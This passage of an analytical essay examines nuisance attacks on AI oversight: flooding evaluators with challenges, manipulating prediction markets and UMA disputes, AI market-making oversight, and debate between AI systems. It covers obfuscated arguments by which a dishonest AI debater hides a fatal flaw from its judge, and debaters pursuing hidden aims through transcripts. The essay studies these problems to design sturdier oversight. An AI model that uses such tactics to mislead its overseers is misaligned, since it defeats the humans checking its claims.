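The large share of newcomers suggests that most of these complaints come from ordinary people with a grievance, since a serial litigant would appear in court records repeatedly. It doesn't rule out an organised campaign, because Cohen-Sasson identified newcomers by name, and a campaign that recruited a different plaintiff for each case would also produce many newcomers.

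Invented reports to curl became rare soon after the project's bounty ended. Someone who wanted to exhaust the maintainers would have had no reason to stop then, which suggests that most of the senders wanted the money. They may have acted in bad faith, as the curl project said, but their aim was closer to fraud than to a nuisance attack, because they needed the maintainers to believe them.

None of this evidence includes a deliberate flood aimed at an AI regulator, auditor or safety bounty. The closest cases are the few organised hostile campaigns that Schmitz and colleagues recorded, in which people filed large numbers of freedom of information requests or challenges to voters' registrations. Freedom of information is itself a form of oversight, and an attacker who floods it with requests can delay the journalists and campaigners who use it. These campaigns show that people will use AI to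 flood an institution on purpose, at least when the motive is political.

The lack of a known attack on AI oversight is only weak evidence that none has happened. The dataset includes a surge only if somebody noticed it and said publicly that AI was involved. An attacker who sent 20 plausible complaints a week to a team already receiving hundreds would probably go unnoticed, because the complaints would look like all the others. A flood of honest complaints therefore makes an attack easier to hide. It also means an attack takes less effort, because a busy team needs only a few more cases to fall badly behind.

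An attack can also succeed with few filings. If the FTC was right about ViroPharma, 46 filings over about six years were enough to delay its competitors, without any help from AI. A developer with good lawyers could do the same to an AI evaluator today, and AI would cut only part of the cost of a few well-argued challenges. Schmitz and colleagues warn about a less wealthy challenger, the "vexatious litigant" who files one hopeless case after another. Courts have been able to deal with such people individually because the effort of filing kept them rare, and AI removes much of that effort.

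## Who pays when oversight runs as a market or as a debate between AIs?

A maintainer gets nothing for finding that a report is worthless. But in a prediction market, where people bet on whether something will happen, anyone who notices a wrong price can make money by correcting it. Some researchers hope to oversee AI with such markets, while others would have two AI systems debate in front of a judge. A debate has no built-in payment for the side that answers a bad argument, so its designers have to keep that side's work small.

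### Earning money by answering an attack

Suppose traders can bet on whether an independent laboratory will confirm the evaluator's finding that the developer's model is unsafe. A share pays $1 if the laboratory confirms the finding and nothing if it doesn't. The price is 80 cents, which implies an 80% chance of confirmation, and we assume this is right. The developer wants its customers to see a lower price, so it bets against confirmation by selling 10,000 shares, which pushes the price down to 60 cents. It receives an average of 70 cents for shares worth 80 cents each, so it expects to lose $1,000.

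Traders who know the right price can buy 10,000 shares while the price climbs back to 80 cents. They also pay 70 cents a share on average, so they expect to gain $1,000. The developer has in effect paid them to undo its attack. Ten such attacks would earn the honest traders $10,000, whereas ten nuisance challenges would exhaust the evaluator's budget.

The profit depends heavily on how far the price has moved. If it takes k shares to move the price by one cent, pushing it d cents from the right level takes kd shares, at an average of d/2 cents from that level. The attacker's expected loss, and the gain to whoever pushes the price back, is

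kd² / 2 cents.

In the example, k is 500 and d is 20, which gives a profit of $1,000. A push of five cents would give only $62.50, because a quarter of the distance earns a sixteenth of the profit. If a trader needs two hours of work at $50 an hour, or $100 in total, to be sure of the right price, only the larger push is worth correcting.

The economists Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued in 2009 that a manipulator can make a market more accurate. They adapted a standard model of trading, in which traders can pay for better information, and added a manipulator who cares about the price as well as profit. If the other traders know which way the manipulator leans on average, they allow for it, and the average price doesn't change. But they can't allow for their uncertainty about how far the manipulator will push. That uncertainty makes it more profitable to know the right price, so traders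 spend more on information, and what they learn can outweigh the effect of the manipulation.

An attacker with enough to gain outside the market will still accept the loss. If keeping the price at 60 cents for a day won the developer a $50,000 contract, it would be worth the $1,000 loss. The honest traders would also gain, and only the customer who believed the price would be worse off.

### What happened when researchers pushed prices

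In the largest field test, traders corrected prices much less than this reasoning suggests. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) studied 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet on politics, AI, sport and many other topics. They randomly raised each market's price by five percentage points, lowered it by five points or left it alone. This opened a gap of about ten points between the average prices in the raised and lowered groups, and they then measured how quickly other traders closed it.

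| Time after the bets | Gap between the groups | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | None |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Some markets had ended within the 60 days, and their final prices depended on events. Without them, traders had undone 41% of the push.

Busier markets recovered faster. After a week, traders had undone 33% of the push in markets with more participants than the median and 17% in the rest. They had undone 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus carried the same question and 23% elsewhere. This second difference is less certain, and only about 9% of the markets had a matching Metaculus question. An outside estimate gives traders a reason to think a price is wrong. Without one, they may take a price of 55% as a sign that somebody knows something.

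Traders also had very little to gain by correcting prices. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than $2 to move. At a price near 50%, $2 buys about 380 shares that each pay at most one cent, so a trader who reversed the push would have gained about ten cents on average. At the time, Manifold's users could only donate their winnings to charity. Given such small rewards, it is perhaps surprising that they corrected prices as much as they did.

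Real money did not change the result much. In a follow-up with 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by four points at an average cost of $15.72. Other traders again pushed prices part of the way back within a week. But these markets were still small, and the largest single push cost $175.

Hanson and Oprea assume that traders know a manipulator may be present and can expect to earn enough to justify their research. The experiment suggests that these conditions fail in thin markets, where few people trade, but it doesn't refute their result. A market on whether one laboratory will confirm one safety test would probably be thin. An overseer could attract traders with a subsidy. It would then be paying for its own defence again, but it could at least fix the sum in advance.

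Correcting the price also requires capital. The honest traders in the example have to pay $7,000 for their 10,000 shares and then wait for the laboratory's verdict. If they could earn 5% a year elsewhere, waiting costs them $350 a year, so a three-year wait would use up the whole expected profit. They also have a one-in-five chance of losing the $7,000. An attacker who pushed the price down ten times would force them to find up to $70,000 before the first bet paid out, and they might run out of money even though every correction was profitable on average.

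### When traders dispute the result

The traders get their money only if somebody correctly declares what happened. Polymarket, a much larger prediction market, leaves most of these decisions to UMA, a service that settles questions of fact for programs running on a blockchain. UMA calls itself an "optimistic oracle" because it accepts an answer unless someone objects. According to Polymarket's guide for users and UMA's description of its voting, a dispute goes through these steps:

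1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone can dispute the proposal within two hours by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the outcome stands.
3. A first dispute leads to a new proposal, with another chance to object.
4. If someone disputes the new proposal as well, both sides submit evidence for one or two days, and people who have deposited UMA's digital tokens then vote.
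5. The voters commit to secret votes on one day and reveal them on the next. An outcome needs the support of 65% of all deposited tokens. Voters who abstained or chose a losing outcome forfeit part of their deposit to the majority.

An undisputed market settles in about two hours, while a disputed one takes four to six days. UMA reports that 99.8% of requests never reach a vote.

The losing side of a dispute pays the winner. *UMIP-188*, a 2025 proposal to change UMA's fees, describes the usual $750 as a $250 fee plus a $500 deposit. The winner recovers its own money and receives half of the loser's deposit, and UMA takes the rest. An unjustified dispute has the following result, based on the average cost of a vote in 2025.

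| | Pays in | Receives | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest proposer | $750 | $1,000 | Gains $250 |
| Mistaken disputer | $750 | Nothing | Loses $750 |
| UMA | $584 to refund voters' transaction fees | $500 | Loses $84 |

The honest proposer gains from this, but the table leaves out the voters' time. UMA had around 300 voters at the time. If each spent ten minutes on a dispute and valued an hour at $30, their time would be worth $1,500, and the total cost of the vote would be about $2,080. That is 2.8 times what the disputer loses. This cost ratio is much lower than the 20 in the running example, but still above 1.

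Voters' attention was also running short. They faced an average of six questions per voting round and sometimes more than 20, and a defender of the proposal thought they could handle about 25 at most. Few of the questions were hard, since more than 90% of the voting power agreed in 98% of votes. *UMIP-188* attributes the obvious mistakes mainly to people racing to propose first, accidents, newcomers, and traders trying to move a market's odds.

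Those traders come close to mounting a nuisance attack. Suppose a trader holds 100,000 shares in an outcome that has plainly lost. If a hopeless dispute keeps the shares trading at two cents for a few more days, the trader can sell them for $2,000, which more than covers the $750 bond. *UMIP-188* doesn't report how many disputes had this motive.

Everyone else in the market has to wait. If traders have $10 million in a market and could earn 5% a year on it elsewhere, a five-day delay costs them about $6,800. An attacker could cause that delay by disputing two correct proposals in a row and would lose $1,500, so the cost ratio would be about 4.6 before counting the voters' time. The bonds compensate the two proposers but not the traders.

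Sincere disagreement can also cause delay. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes how a dispute held up a market on peace between the United States and Iran in June 2026. The two countries had announced an interim agreement, but the market's rules required a "permanent" end to hostilities. The meaning of "unsafe" is at least as hard to agree on, so a market on an AI safety finding might see many honest disputes, and an attacker's disputes would be hard to tell from them.

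### How UMA changed the rules

*UMIP-188* proposed raising the fee from $250 to $500, which would have increased the usual bond to $1,000. Opponents objected that this would exclude ordinary users and leave some false outcomes undisputed. One opponent was considering building a service in which AI systems would post claims for others to dispute, and was willing to risk $250 on each claim but not $500. The proposal's defender replied that a larger bond would also increase the reward for a correct dispute. The fee was still $250 in August 2026.

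That reward, meant to compensate defenders, can also attract attackers. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) reports that some people encouraged newcomers to make bad proposals and then disputed them for profit. The newcomer lost $750, and the person who gave the advice gained $250.

UMA responded by letting Polymarket restrict who can propose, while anyone can still dispute. The initial list had 37 proposers who had each made at least 20 proposals in three months and been right more than 95% of the time. Their combined accuracy was 99.7%, compared with 85.8% for everybody else. An undisputed proposal earned only about $5, according to an opponent of *UMIP-188*. If every mistake is disputed, a proposer who risks $750 to earn $5 makes money only by being right more than 99.3% of the time. On those terms, the listed proposers would have earned nearly $3 per proposal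 on average, and the others would have lost about $100.

Wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). The mix of markets may have differed between August and September, the two months compared, but a fall of that size is unlikely to be entirely a coincidence. UMA soon lowered the requirement to five proposals, and the list had grown to 177 by November. The drawback is that someone has to run the list. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* gives that job, and the discretion to depart from the criteria, to Risk Labs, the organisation that develops UMA.

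The 65% threshold also dates from 2025. In April, *Increase SPAT to 65%* proposed raising it from 50% so that a narrow majority could not impose a doubtful answer. If no outcome reaches the threshold, the voters try again, and after five repeats UMA deletes the question unresolved. The change would have affected only 6 of the 291 votes so far that year. But it makes obstruction easier, because holders of just over 35% of the deposited tokens can now block any outcome by voting together.

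Such a block is conceivable because a few people hold most of the tokens. The Defiant (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that the ten largest accounts cast more than half the votes in most disputed Polymarket markets. In about a fifth of disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the answer. Polymarket had already recorded more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026, more than in all of 2025. The number of markets has also grown, so the rise in disputes doesn't show that the list of approved proposers stopped working.

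In July 2026, the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) audited a new UMA contract for Polymarket's latest system. UMA's software now opens each question and sets the bond and the time for objections, within limits. It can also reject malformed questions before committing any money. After a first dispute, the contract still opens a new round automatically. OpenZeppelin noted that the code doesn't limit how long a market can remain unresolved, so traders depend on UMA's staff to resolve it.

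The clearest attack on an honest participant came a month later and involved no false answer. In *Request to refund 37,875 USDC.e burned by self-disputing 86 poisoned requests*, the operator of an automated proposer describes how someone copied 7,605 genuine Polymarket questions into UMA's system in about 15 hours. At least 88 of the copies had an objection period of almost 32 years instead of the usual few minutes or hours. The operator's software answered those 88 correctly, which locked up $55,250 in bonds until 2058.

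The only way to get the money out sooner was to dispute the answers. The operator disputed 86 of them, which meant posting another $54,250, and expected to get back $70,625 of the combined $108,500. The other $37,875 would go to UMA under its normal rules, though the operator asked for a refund. After subtracting the new deposit, the operator would recover only $16,375 of the $54,250 originally trapped in these questions. As in a nuisance suit, the operator had to pay to get out, because the rules charge for a dispute whether or not the person filing it had a choice. This is one person's account, but readers can check the transactions on the blockchain. Nobody has established who copied the questions or what they hoped to gain.

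### Markets run by AI models

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a way to oversee AI called AI safety via market making. One AI model acts as the market by predicting what a human will believe about a question after hearing all the arguments. A second model, the trader, produces whatever argument will move that prediction the most. The two repeat this until no further argument moves the prediction. The human then gives a final opinion, which the developer uses to train the first model.

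A false claim should not burden the honest side in this scheme. If the claim moves the prediction from 80% to 50%, a trader can earn a reward for a rebuttal that moves it back 30 points, a reward that wasn't available before the false claim. If the market model predicts the rebuttal, the false claim won't move the prediction at all. The scheme needs a trader that optimises only for its next argument, because one that planned ahead could collect 30 points for a false claim and another 30 for refuting it. In an ordinary market, someone who pushed a price down and back up would gain nothing.

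Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran some of the first experiments. They used the same AI model as both market and trader, allowed up to ten predictions, and stopped earlier if the last three were within 20 percentage points of one another. They checked whether the final answer was right more often than the first. On five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, the Qwen models improved by six to ten percentage points on average. OpenAI's models ranged from a gain of almost three points to a loss of one. The two OpenAI models that anyone can download did worse on four of the five sets.

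These experiments can't show whether false claims burden honest traders, because there was only one trader. Gho and colleagues assumed that both models took part in good faith, and they say the scheme's resistance to adversaries is unexplored. No money changed hands, so the trader lost nothing by making a false argument. The market model's work was limited by the cap of ten predictions rather than by any payment. A better test would include a trader paid to mislead and an honest one with a limited budget, and measure how much work each has to do.

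The reward for a rebuttal is also useless if nobody can find one. If a market model predicts that a false argument will go unanswered, it will also predict, correctly, that the human will believe it. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in debates.

### Arguments that cost too much to refute

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question in front of a judge, usually a human who could not answer it alone. The honest debater should have an advantage because a long argument fails if one of its steps is false. The honest debater can point to that step, and the judge only has to check that one.

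Two years later, Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano reported a serious obstacle they had found in experiments with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal mistake that the other side had little hope of finding. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose a debater claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, but it is actually the product of two large primes. The honest debater can run a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater then divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 100 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Any general method for finding the false claim could also be used to factor the number, and no publicly known method can do that quickly.

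The judge in this example could also run the test, but most important oversight questions have no such test. Suppose the developer's AI argues that a model is safe by making 1,000 separate claims about its behaviour. Each claim costs $2 to produce and $40 to check. The evaluator's AI has seen the model do something dangerous, which shows that at least one claim is false. Checking them all would cost $40,000, while the developer spent $2,000 to produce them, the same ratio as in the running example.

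The judge needs a default rule for an objection that doesn't identify the mistake. If such objections fail, a dishonest debater wins with any argument that is complicated enough. If they succeed, a dishonest debater can defeat a sound argument of 1,000 steps just by saying it must contain a mistake. A human court can consider which side has been more reliable in the past, but that would not help a judge train an AI system whose reliability is in question.

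### Limiting the honest side's work

One solution is to make both debaters argue about a procedure that neither chose during the debate. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras called this doubly-efficient debate, because it limits both the honest debater's work and the judge's. The original theory of debate limited only the judge's work, and the honest debater's computing could grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

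Suppose a question has an agreed procedure of 10,000 steps, such as reading each log from a safety test and combining the results by fixed rules. One debater states the result at each step. The other runs the procedure too and points to the first step where their results differ, and the judge checks that step. The honest debater's work is roughly proportional to the number of steps, however much computing the dishonest debater uses, and the judge makes only a few judgements. Blockchain dispute games check computations in a similar way.

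This guarantee assumes that such a procedure exists, that the honest debater has enough compute to run it, and that a human can judge any single step. Human judgement also varies, so one version of the theory assigns probabilities to the possible answers at each step. This version requires that small errors in these probabilities have a limited effect on the final result. Many safety questions don't satisfy the first assumption. An AI model might recognise that a plan is dangerous, as an experienced engineer would, without being able to write down a procedure that reaches that conclusion through steps a human can check.

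*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) removes the need for an agreed procedure. One debater, the prover, can again divide a claim into smaller claims however it likes. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each smaller claim is true, rather than find the false one. The prover then has to choose one claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim alone.

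In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator knows that one of the 100 claims is false but not which, so it gives each a 99% chance of being true. These estimates are honest and accurate on average, and they take hardly any work because the estimator doesn't check any of the claims. If the prover can't factor the number either, it can't tell which estimates are wrong, so the flaw hidden in its argument no longer helps it.

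*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) summarises the theorem as showing that an honest debater can win with computing resources comparable to a dishonest opponent's. This suggests a ratio of effort near 1 between the two sides, like the one Giuli and colleagues achieved in their library network, although "comparable" in such a theorem can still mean a large multiple. The guarantee is also weaker than that of doubly-efficient debate, where the honest side's work doesn't depend on how much work the opponent does.

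The theorem also assumes stability, which roughly means that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. Suppose an honest prover has a true claim that depends on 100 smaller ones, all true but hard to check. If the estimator gives each a probability of 99% and treats them as independent, the chance that all are true is only 37%. The prover might be unable to show that any particular 99% should be 100%, and would then lose. It would need an argument that doesn't depend on so many things being almost certain.

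The method in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but an honest prover may fail to establish a true one. The choice of prover therefore decides what happens when a true claim can't be established. Requiring the developer to prove that its model is safe will delay some safe models, while requiring the evaluator to prove that the model is dangerous will leave some dangerous models on sale and let the developer protect itself by making the question as complicated as possible.

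These guarantees apply to ideal debaters, and real AI models may fall short of that standard. An honest estimator must be well calibrated, because a model that assigned 99.99% to each of the 100 claims would endorse the false conclusion with 99% confidence. An experiment on obfuscation would need to record how much computing each side used, since win counts alone would not show whether the honest side could win with a practical amount of computing.

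### Paying for the defence or limiting it

A market doesn't limit how much work an honest trader does, but the trader can walk away if the expected profit doesn't justify the work. This protects the trader better than it protects the public, because a wrong price remains when correcting it is unprofitable. An honest debater who walks away loses the debate, and no prize compensates it for its work, so the rules have to ensure that it can always give a sufficient answer with a manageable amount of work.

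Who bears those costs depends on who runs the debate. A developer that uses debate to train a model pays for both sides and can give them equal budgets. The debaters have no obvious reason to make a nuisance attack, because training rewards them only for winning. But if a company and a nonprofit each paid for their own AI debater, the company might spend $1 million on computing and the nonprofit only $50,000. A guarantee that assumes comparable resources would not help the nonprofit. The debate would need a limit on what each side could spend, as a court might limit the length of written submissions.

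A debater could also want something other than victory. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that the existing theorems are about reaching the right verdict, and that a debater can follow the rules honestly while pursuing another aim, such as revealing information through the transcript. The paper is not about nuisance attacks, but the gap it identifies would matter for them too. A company that wanted a three-month delay would be content to lose the debate afterwards, so a proof that the honest side wins would not deter it, but a fixed number of rounds and a deadline would.

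Markets may eventually use AI debates to settle their disputes. The defender of *UMIP-188* expected UMA to develop cheaper dispute resolution, probably with AI, and to send only rare cases to human voters. That would reduce the voters' workload but give traders a financial reason to construct obfuscated arguments. A trader with $100,000 at stake could afford to spend $20,000 on an argument that nobody can refute in two days, and the risk of losing a $750 bond would do little to deter them.

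## Does making the loser pay deter nuisance challenges?

The loser of a UMA dispute forfeits a fixed deposit, however much work the dispute caused. Fee-shifting instead makes the loser pay some or all of the winner's actual costs. The survey *Indemnity of Legal Fees* (Katz, 1998) reports that most Western courts shift at least some fees, while US courts generally leave each side to pay its own lawyers. In the simplest model, a loser-pays rule completely stops the nuisance challenge in the running example. It works less well against attackers who can't pay or who want delay, and evidence from real courts doesn't show how many nuisance suits it prevents.

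### Why a free defence removes the threat

In Rosenberg and Shavell's original model, the defendant settles because a defence costs money even if the plaintiff then withdraws. They also solved a version in which the loser pays, counting a plaintiff who withdraws as the loser. A defendant who spends $200 on a defence then gets the $200 back, and so has no reason to settle. Without a settlement, the plaintiff can't recover even the $25 filing cost, and so doesn't file.

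In the running example, the evaluator would spend $40,000 answering the challenge, and the developer would have to repay it. Going on to a hearing would be worse for the developer, because its expected award would still be only $10,000 and it would have a 98% chance of paying both sides' costs, which total $70,000, for an expected cost of $68,600. It would do better to drop the challenge and lose $42,000, including the filing fee, and better still not to file.

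A hearing is worthwhile for the challenger only if

pD > (1 − p)(c + B),

where p is the chance of winning, D is the amount at stake, and c and B are the challenger's and defender's costs. In the running example, this requires a chance of winning above 12.3%, compared with 6% when each side pays its own costs.

Rosenberg and Shavell conclude that nobody below the higher threshold would file, but this is slightly too strong. Their proof compares going to a hearing with withdrawing at no cost, whereas a developer that withdraws after the evaluator has answered owes $40,000. A developer with a 6% chance of winning would expect to lose $35,800 at a hearing, so it would continue rather than withdraw, and the evaluator would concede up to $34,200 to avoid the hearing. This exception begins at about a 5.3% chance of winning, and a challenge stops being a nuisance at 6.4%, so it covers only a narrow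 range of nuisance challenges.

Katz warns that a loser-pays rule may do little against nuisance suits that a defendant can't recognise before trial. Its effect depends on the mix of challengers. In the earlier example where the evaluator considered every chance of winning equally likely, a loser-pays rule would reduce its best offer from $40,000 to nothing. Challengers with less than a 12.3% chance would now drop out if there were no offer. An offer would pay all of them, which would cost more than the evaluator could save by settling with a few stronger challengers. If weak challengers were rarer, the evaluator might still make an offer, and bluffers could collect it.

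### Strong cases and small budgets

Loser-pays rules make strong challenges cheaper to pursue. The challenger's expected cost of a hearing changes from c to (1 − p)(c + B), which is lower whenever its chance of winning is above

B / (c + B).

This is two-thirds in Rosenberg and Shavell's first example and 57% in the running example.

The change matters most when the stakes are small. Suppose a civil-society group has a 70% chance of getting an error in an audit report corrected, and the correction is worth $40,000 to the group. With the same costs as in the running example, the group would lose $4,000 on average if each side paid its own costs. If the loser paid, it would gain $5,000 on average, so it might file a challenge it would otherwise have abandoned.

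The total number of challenges could therefore rise. Partly for this reason, Rosenberg and Shavell caution that their result is not a recommendation to adopt the rule. Rasmusen thinks extra suits from people with good cases improve both efficiency and justice, even though they add to the courts' workload. An AI evaluator with a small staff might struggle with the extra work even if it wants to correct its errors.

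Making the loser pay also raises the group's possible loss from $32,000 to $72,000, and it has a 30% chance of losing. With only $60,000 in reserve, it would be risking bankruptcy for an average gain of $5,000. Katz's survey finds that loser-pays rules discourage people who dislike risk, whatever the merits of their case. A large developer that files many challenges can treat an occasional $72,000 loss as a business expense.

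Making the loser pay also deters honest challenges that are unlikely to win. In the running example, a challenger with a 10% chance of winning would gain $18,000 on average if each side paid its own costs. If the loser paid, and the challenger wanted a ruling rather than a settlement, it would lose $15,000 on average. Katz notes that suits brought to test or clarify the law can be valuable to society despite poor odds. Deterring such challenges is a particular concern in AI auditing, where few rulings exist to clarify the criteria.

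### Attackers who would file anyway

Making the loser pay does little to deter an attacker without money. Suppose a shell company with only $5,000 files the challenge. The evaluator would spend $40,000 and could recover at most $5,000, so it would still concede up to $35,000 to avoid answering. An attacker could deliberately set up such a company, unless the rules required the company to post security in advance.

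Under a loser-pays rule, an attacker that files a challenge to gain time and then drops it pays $42,000 instead of $2,000. A developer still profits if it gains more than that while the evaluator prepares its answer. If the developer continues to a hearing three months later, it needs to gain more than $60,600 from the delay, or about $20,200 a month, compared with $7,300 a month without the rule. A successful AI product could easily earn that much.

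Repayment may also come too late. If the evaluator has to wait a year to recover its costs, an attacker can still exhaust the evaluator's $400,000 budget and win by default. The attacker would eventually owe that $400,000 on top of its filing fees, but the total is less than the $500,000 it gains. If honest challenges have already used $320,000 of the budget, the attack costs only $86,000. A loan could keep the evaluator going, but the lender would have to believe that the evaluator will win and that the attacker will pay.

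Courts also rarely make the loser pay everything. According to Katz, judges allow only the costs they consider reasonable, and some jurisdictions use fixed schedules that can be well below what lawyers charge. The evaluator would pay to avoid any costs it can't recover. If the developer can set the settlement amount, filing is profitable unless the evaluator expects to recover at least 95% of its costs. If the two sides bargain on equal terms, an expected recovery of 45% is enough to make filing unprofitable, because the developer also loses money if the talks fail.

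Some American reformers have proposed capping what losers owe at what they spent on their own case. Under this cap, a developer in the running example that filed and then dropped its challenge would owe only $2,000, so the evaluator would still lose $38,000. A loser-pays rule would be just as weak if it applied only after a final decision, because an attacker seeking a settlement would drop the challenge before then.

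Full recovery has a drawback too, because it encourages both sides to spend more. An evaluator with a 98% chance of winning would expect to pay only two cents of each extra dollar it spent. Katz estimated from a simulation that switching US courts to a loser-pays rule would raise spending per case by about 125%. An audit scheme would therefore need to cap recoverable costs. A cap close to the real cost of a competent answer would control spending and leave the evaluator with few unrecovered costs.

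### Florida's experiment

From 1980 to 1985, Florida made the loser of a medical-malpractice case pay the winner's legal fees, to reduce weak claims. Doctors had pushed for the law, but by 1985 they wanted it repealed. The state medical association complained that it had greatly increased legal spending, and cited a case in which a doctor faced a bill of several million dollars for the plaintiff's lawyers.

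The economists Edward Snyder and James Hughes reported in 1990 that claimants dropped 54% of claims under the loser-pays rule and 44% of the others, which suggested that people with weak claims were giving up. Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, found the opposite in a larger set of the state's insurance records. Even in a sample similar to Snyder and Hughes's, claimants dropped 50% of claims under the loser-pays rule and 58% of the others. The results may differ because Snyder and Hughes included older national data, which researchers can no longer obtain.

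Neither result is much evidence about nuisance suits. In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, a nuisance suit ends with a settlement, so it wouldn't count as a dropped claim. A suit that the rule deterred completely wouldn't appear in the records.

The outcomes of the remaining cases are more informative, but a loser-pays rule also affects which cases go to trial. In theory, it leads to more trials, because each side hopes that the other will pay. Helland and Yoon estimated that about a fifth of the cases tried under the rule would otherwise have settled. They couldn't tell which ones, so they calculated the median award without the largest fifth of awards and again without the smallest fifth. They applied a similar method to settlements. The results are in 2011 dollars.

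| | Each side paid its own costs | Loser paid |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' success rate before a judge or jury | 17% | 25% |
| Median award at trial | $225,000 | $335,000 to $685,000 |
| Average settlement | $142,000 to $268,000 | $321,000 |

These figures suggest that plaintiffs brought stronger cases when they risked paying the other side's costs. But the same pattern could appear if higher legal costs had deterred people with small, valid claims, as Hughes and Snyder acknowledged about similar findings of their own. The settlement figures are weak evidence that nuisance suits disappeared. Losing many cheap nuisance settlements would mainly affect the bottom of the range, but the increase was at least $4,000 for the median settlement and $482,000 near the top.

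Researchers also disagree about how the loser-pays rule affects spending. Snyder and Hughes found that it raised defendants' costs by about $13,000 per trial in 1980 dollars, but Helland and Yoon's results were inconclusive.

The timing of claims shows that plaintiffs cared about the rule. People injured in 1984 rushed to file in August and September 1985, just before Florida stopped making losers pay, apparently hoping to stay under the loser-pays rule. A smaller group had rushed to file in 1980 before the rule began. Both rushes make sense if the rule helped people with strong cases and hurt those with weak ones. However, Florida exempted insolvent losers from paying, so someone with no money could benefit from the rule without risking having to pay.

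In 2010, a reform limited the costs a loser had to pay in England's lower-cost patent court, generally to £50,000. The economist Christian Helmers and colleagues later compared its cases with those in the High Court, where the limit didn't apply. They found that patent filings in the lower-cost court increased, and that smaller plaintiffs won less often than before. The threat of a large bill had probably been keeping out some weak cases. But the court simplified its procedures around the same time, which would also have attracted more patent owners.

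Patent owners and injured patients usually want to win. Neither study measured how a loser-pays rule affects challengers who mainly want to burden the other side, so neither shows how well the rule would protect an AI evaluator.

### Charging only one side

A one-way rule makes only one side pay the other's costs if it loses. Many US civil rights, consumer and antitrust laws require a losing defendant to pay the plaintiff's lawyers, but don't require a losing plaintiff to pay the defendant's. An audit scheme could favour challengers in the same way, or it could protect the evaluator by making only the challenger pay after a loss.

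The table compares the two versions with the alternatives. The attacker is the developer in the running example, and the honest challenger is the group with a 70% chance of winning $40,000.

| Rule | Most the attacker could extract | Group's average result | Group's worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own costs | $40,000 | Loses $4,000 | Loses $32,000 |
| Loser pays | Nothing | Gains $5,000 | Loses $72,000 |
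| Only a losing challenger pays | Nothing | Loses $16,000 | Loses $72,000 |
| Only a losing evaluator pays | $40,000 | Gains $17,000 | Loses $32,000 |

Neither one-way rule protects both the evaluator and the group. Charging only losing challengers stops the attack but leaves the group worse off than if everyone paid their own costs. The group does benefit if only a losing evaluator is charged, but this does not deter the attacker, because the evaluator still pays $40,000 for every answer.

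A scheme could avoid some of this conflict by making large developers pay when they lose but exempting individuals and small nonprofits. Developers might then fund a small group to file challenges for them, so the scheme's administrators would need to know who was funding each challenge.

Limited evidence suggests that one-way rules that favour plaintiffs don't necessarily cause a large increase in suits. Katz describes a study of a 1976 US law that made losing defendants pay the plaintiff's legal costs in constitutional rights cases. The study found little evidence of more suits, but some evidence that more cases went to trial and that plaintiffs won a smaller share of them. Plaintiffs may have held out for better settlements because they had less reason to worry about their own legal costs.

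Who writes the rule also matters. *Optimal Fee Shifting Bylaws* (2016) recounts how some companies adopted rules on the costs of shareholder lawsuits after Delaware's supreme court allowed them in 2014. Directors could do this without shareholders' express approval. Delaware's legislature banned the practice a year later. AI evaluators could face a similar problem if they need a developer's permission to test its models. The developer could write an access agreement that makes the evaluator pay all the costs of any dispute over its findings, and the evaluator might have to accept or give up the work.

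### Charging only for hopeless challenges

Another option is to charge challengers only if they lose badly. Chang and Bebchuk (1996), in *An Analysis of Fee Shifting Based on the Margin of Victory*, studied fee-shifting rules that depend on how strong the court considers the case at the end of the trial. They asked when such a rule could lead plaintiffs to sue only if they believed their case was strong enough. The idea is that a plaintiff who loses by a wide margin probably knew beforehand that the case was weak, while one who loses narrowly probably had good reason to try.

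Suppose a panel hearing AI audit disputes would find the developer's challenge, which has a 2% chance of success, hopeless 90% of the time, and an honest challenge with a 30% chance of success hopeless 10% of the time. If losing challengers had to pay the evaluator's $40,000 defence cost only when the panel found their case hopeless, the attacker would expect to pay $36,000 and the honest challenger $4,000. Under an ordinary loser-pays rule, the honest challenger would expect to pay $28,000. The evaluator would expect to bear only $4,000 of the cost of answering the attacker, so it would concede at most that much.

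If an attacker drops its challenge early, the panel has no hearing at which to judge the margin. It would have to assess the original filing or treat every withdrawal as a bad loss. The second approach would discourage honest challengers from withdrawing when they discover they are wrong.

Someone also has to be willing to impose the penalty. Chang and Bebchuk's main example is Rule 11 of the US federal courts, which allows sanctions for baseless filings. Rasmusen describes a 1986 case in which an appeals court required a reluctant trial judge to impose sanctions. The judge cut the award from $58,550 to $1,000, citing mitigating factors. At that rate, the developer would owe about $700 of the evaluator's $40,000. A 1993 amendment let judges choose whether to impose sanctions, possibly in response to this kind of resistance.

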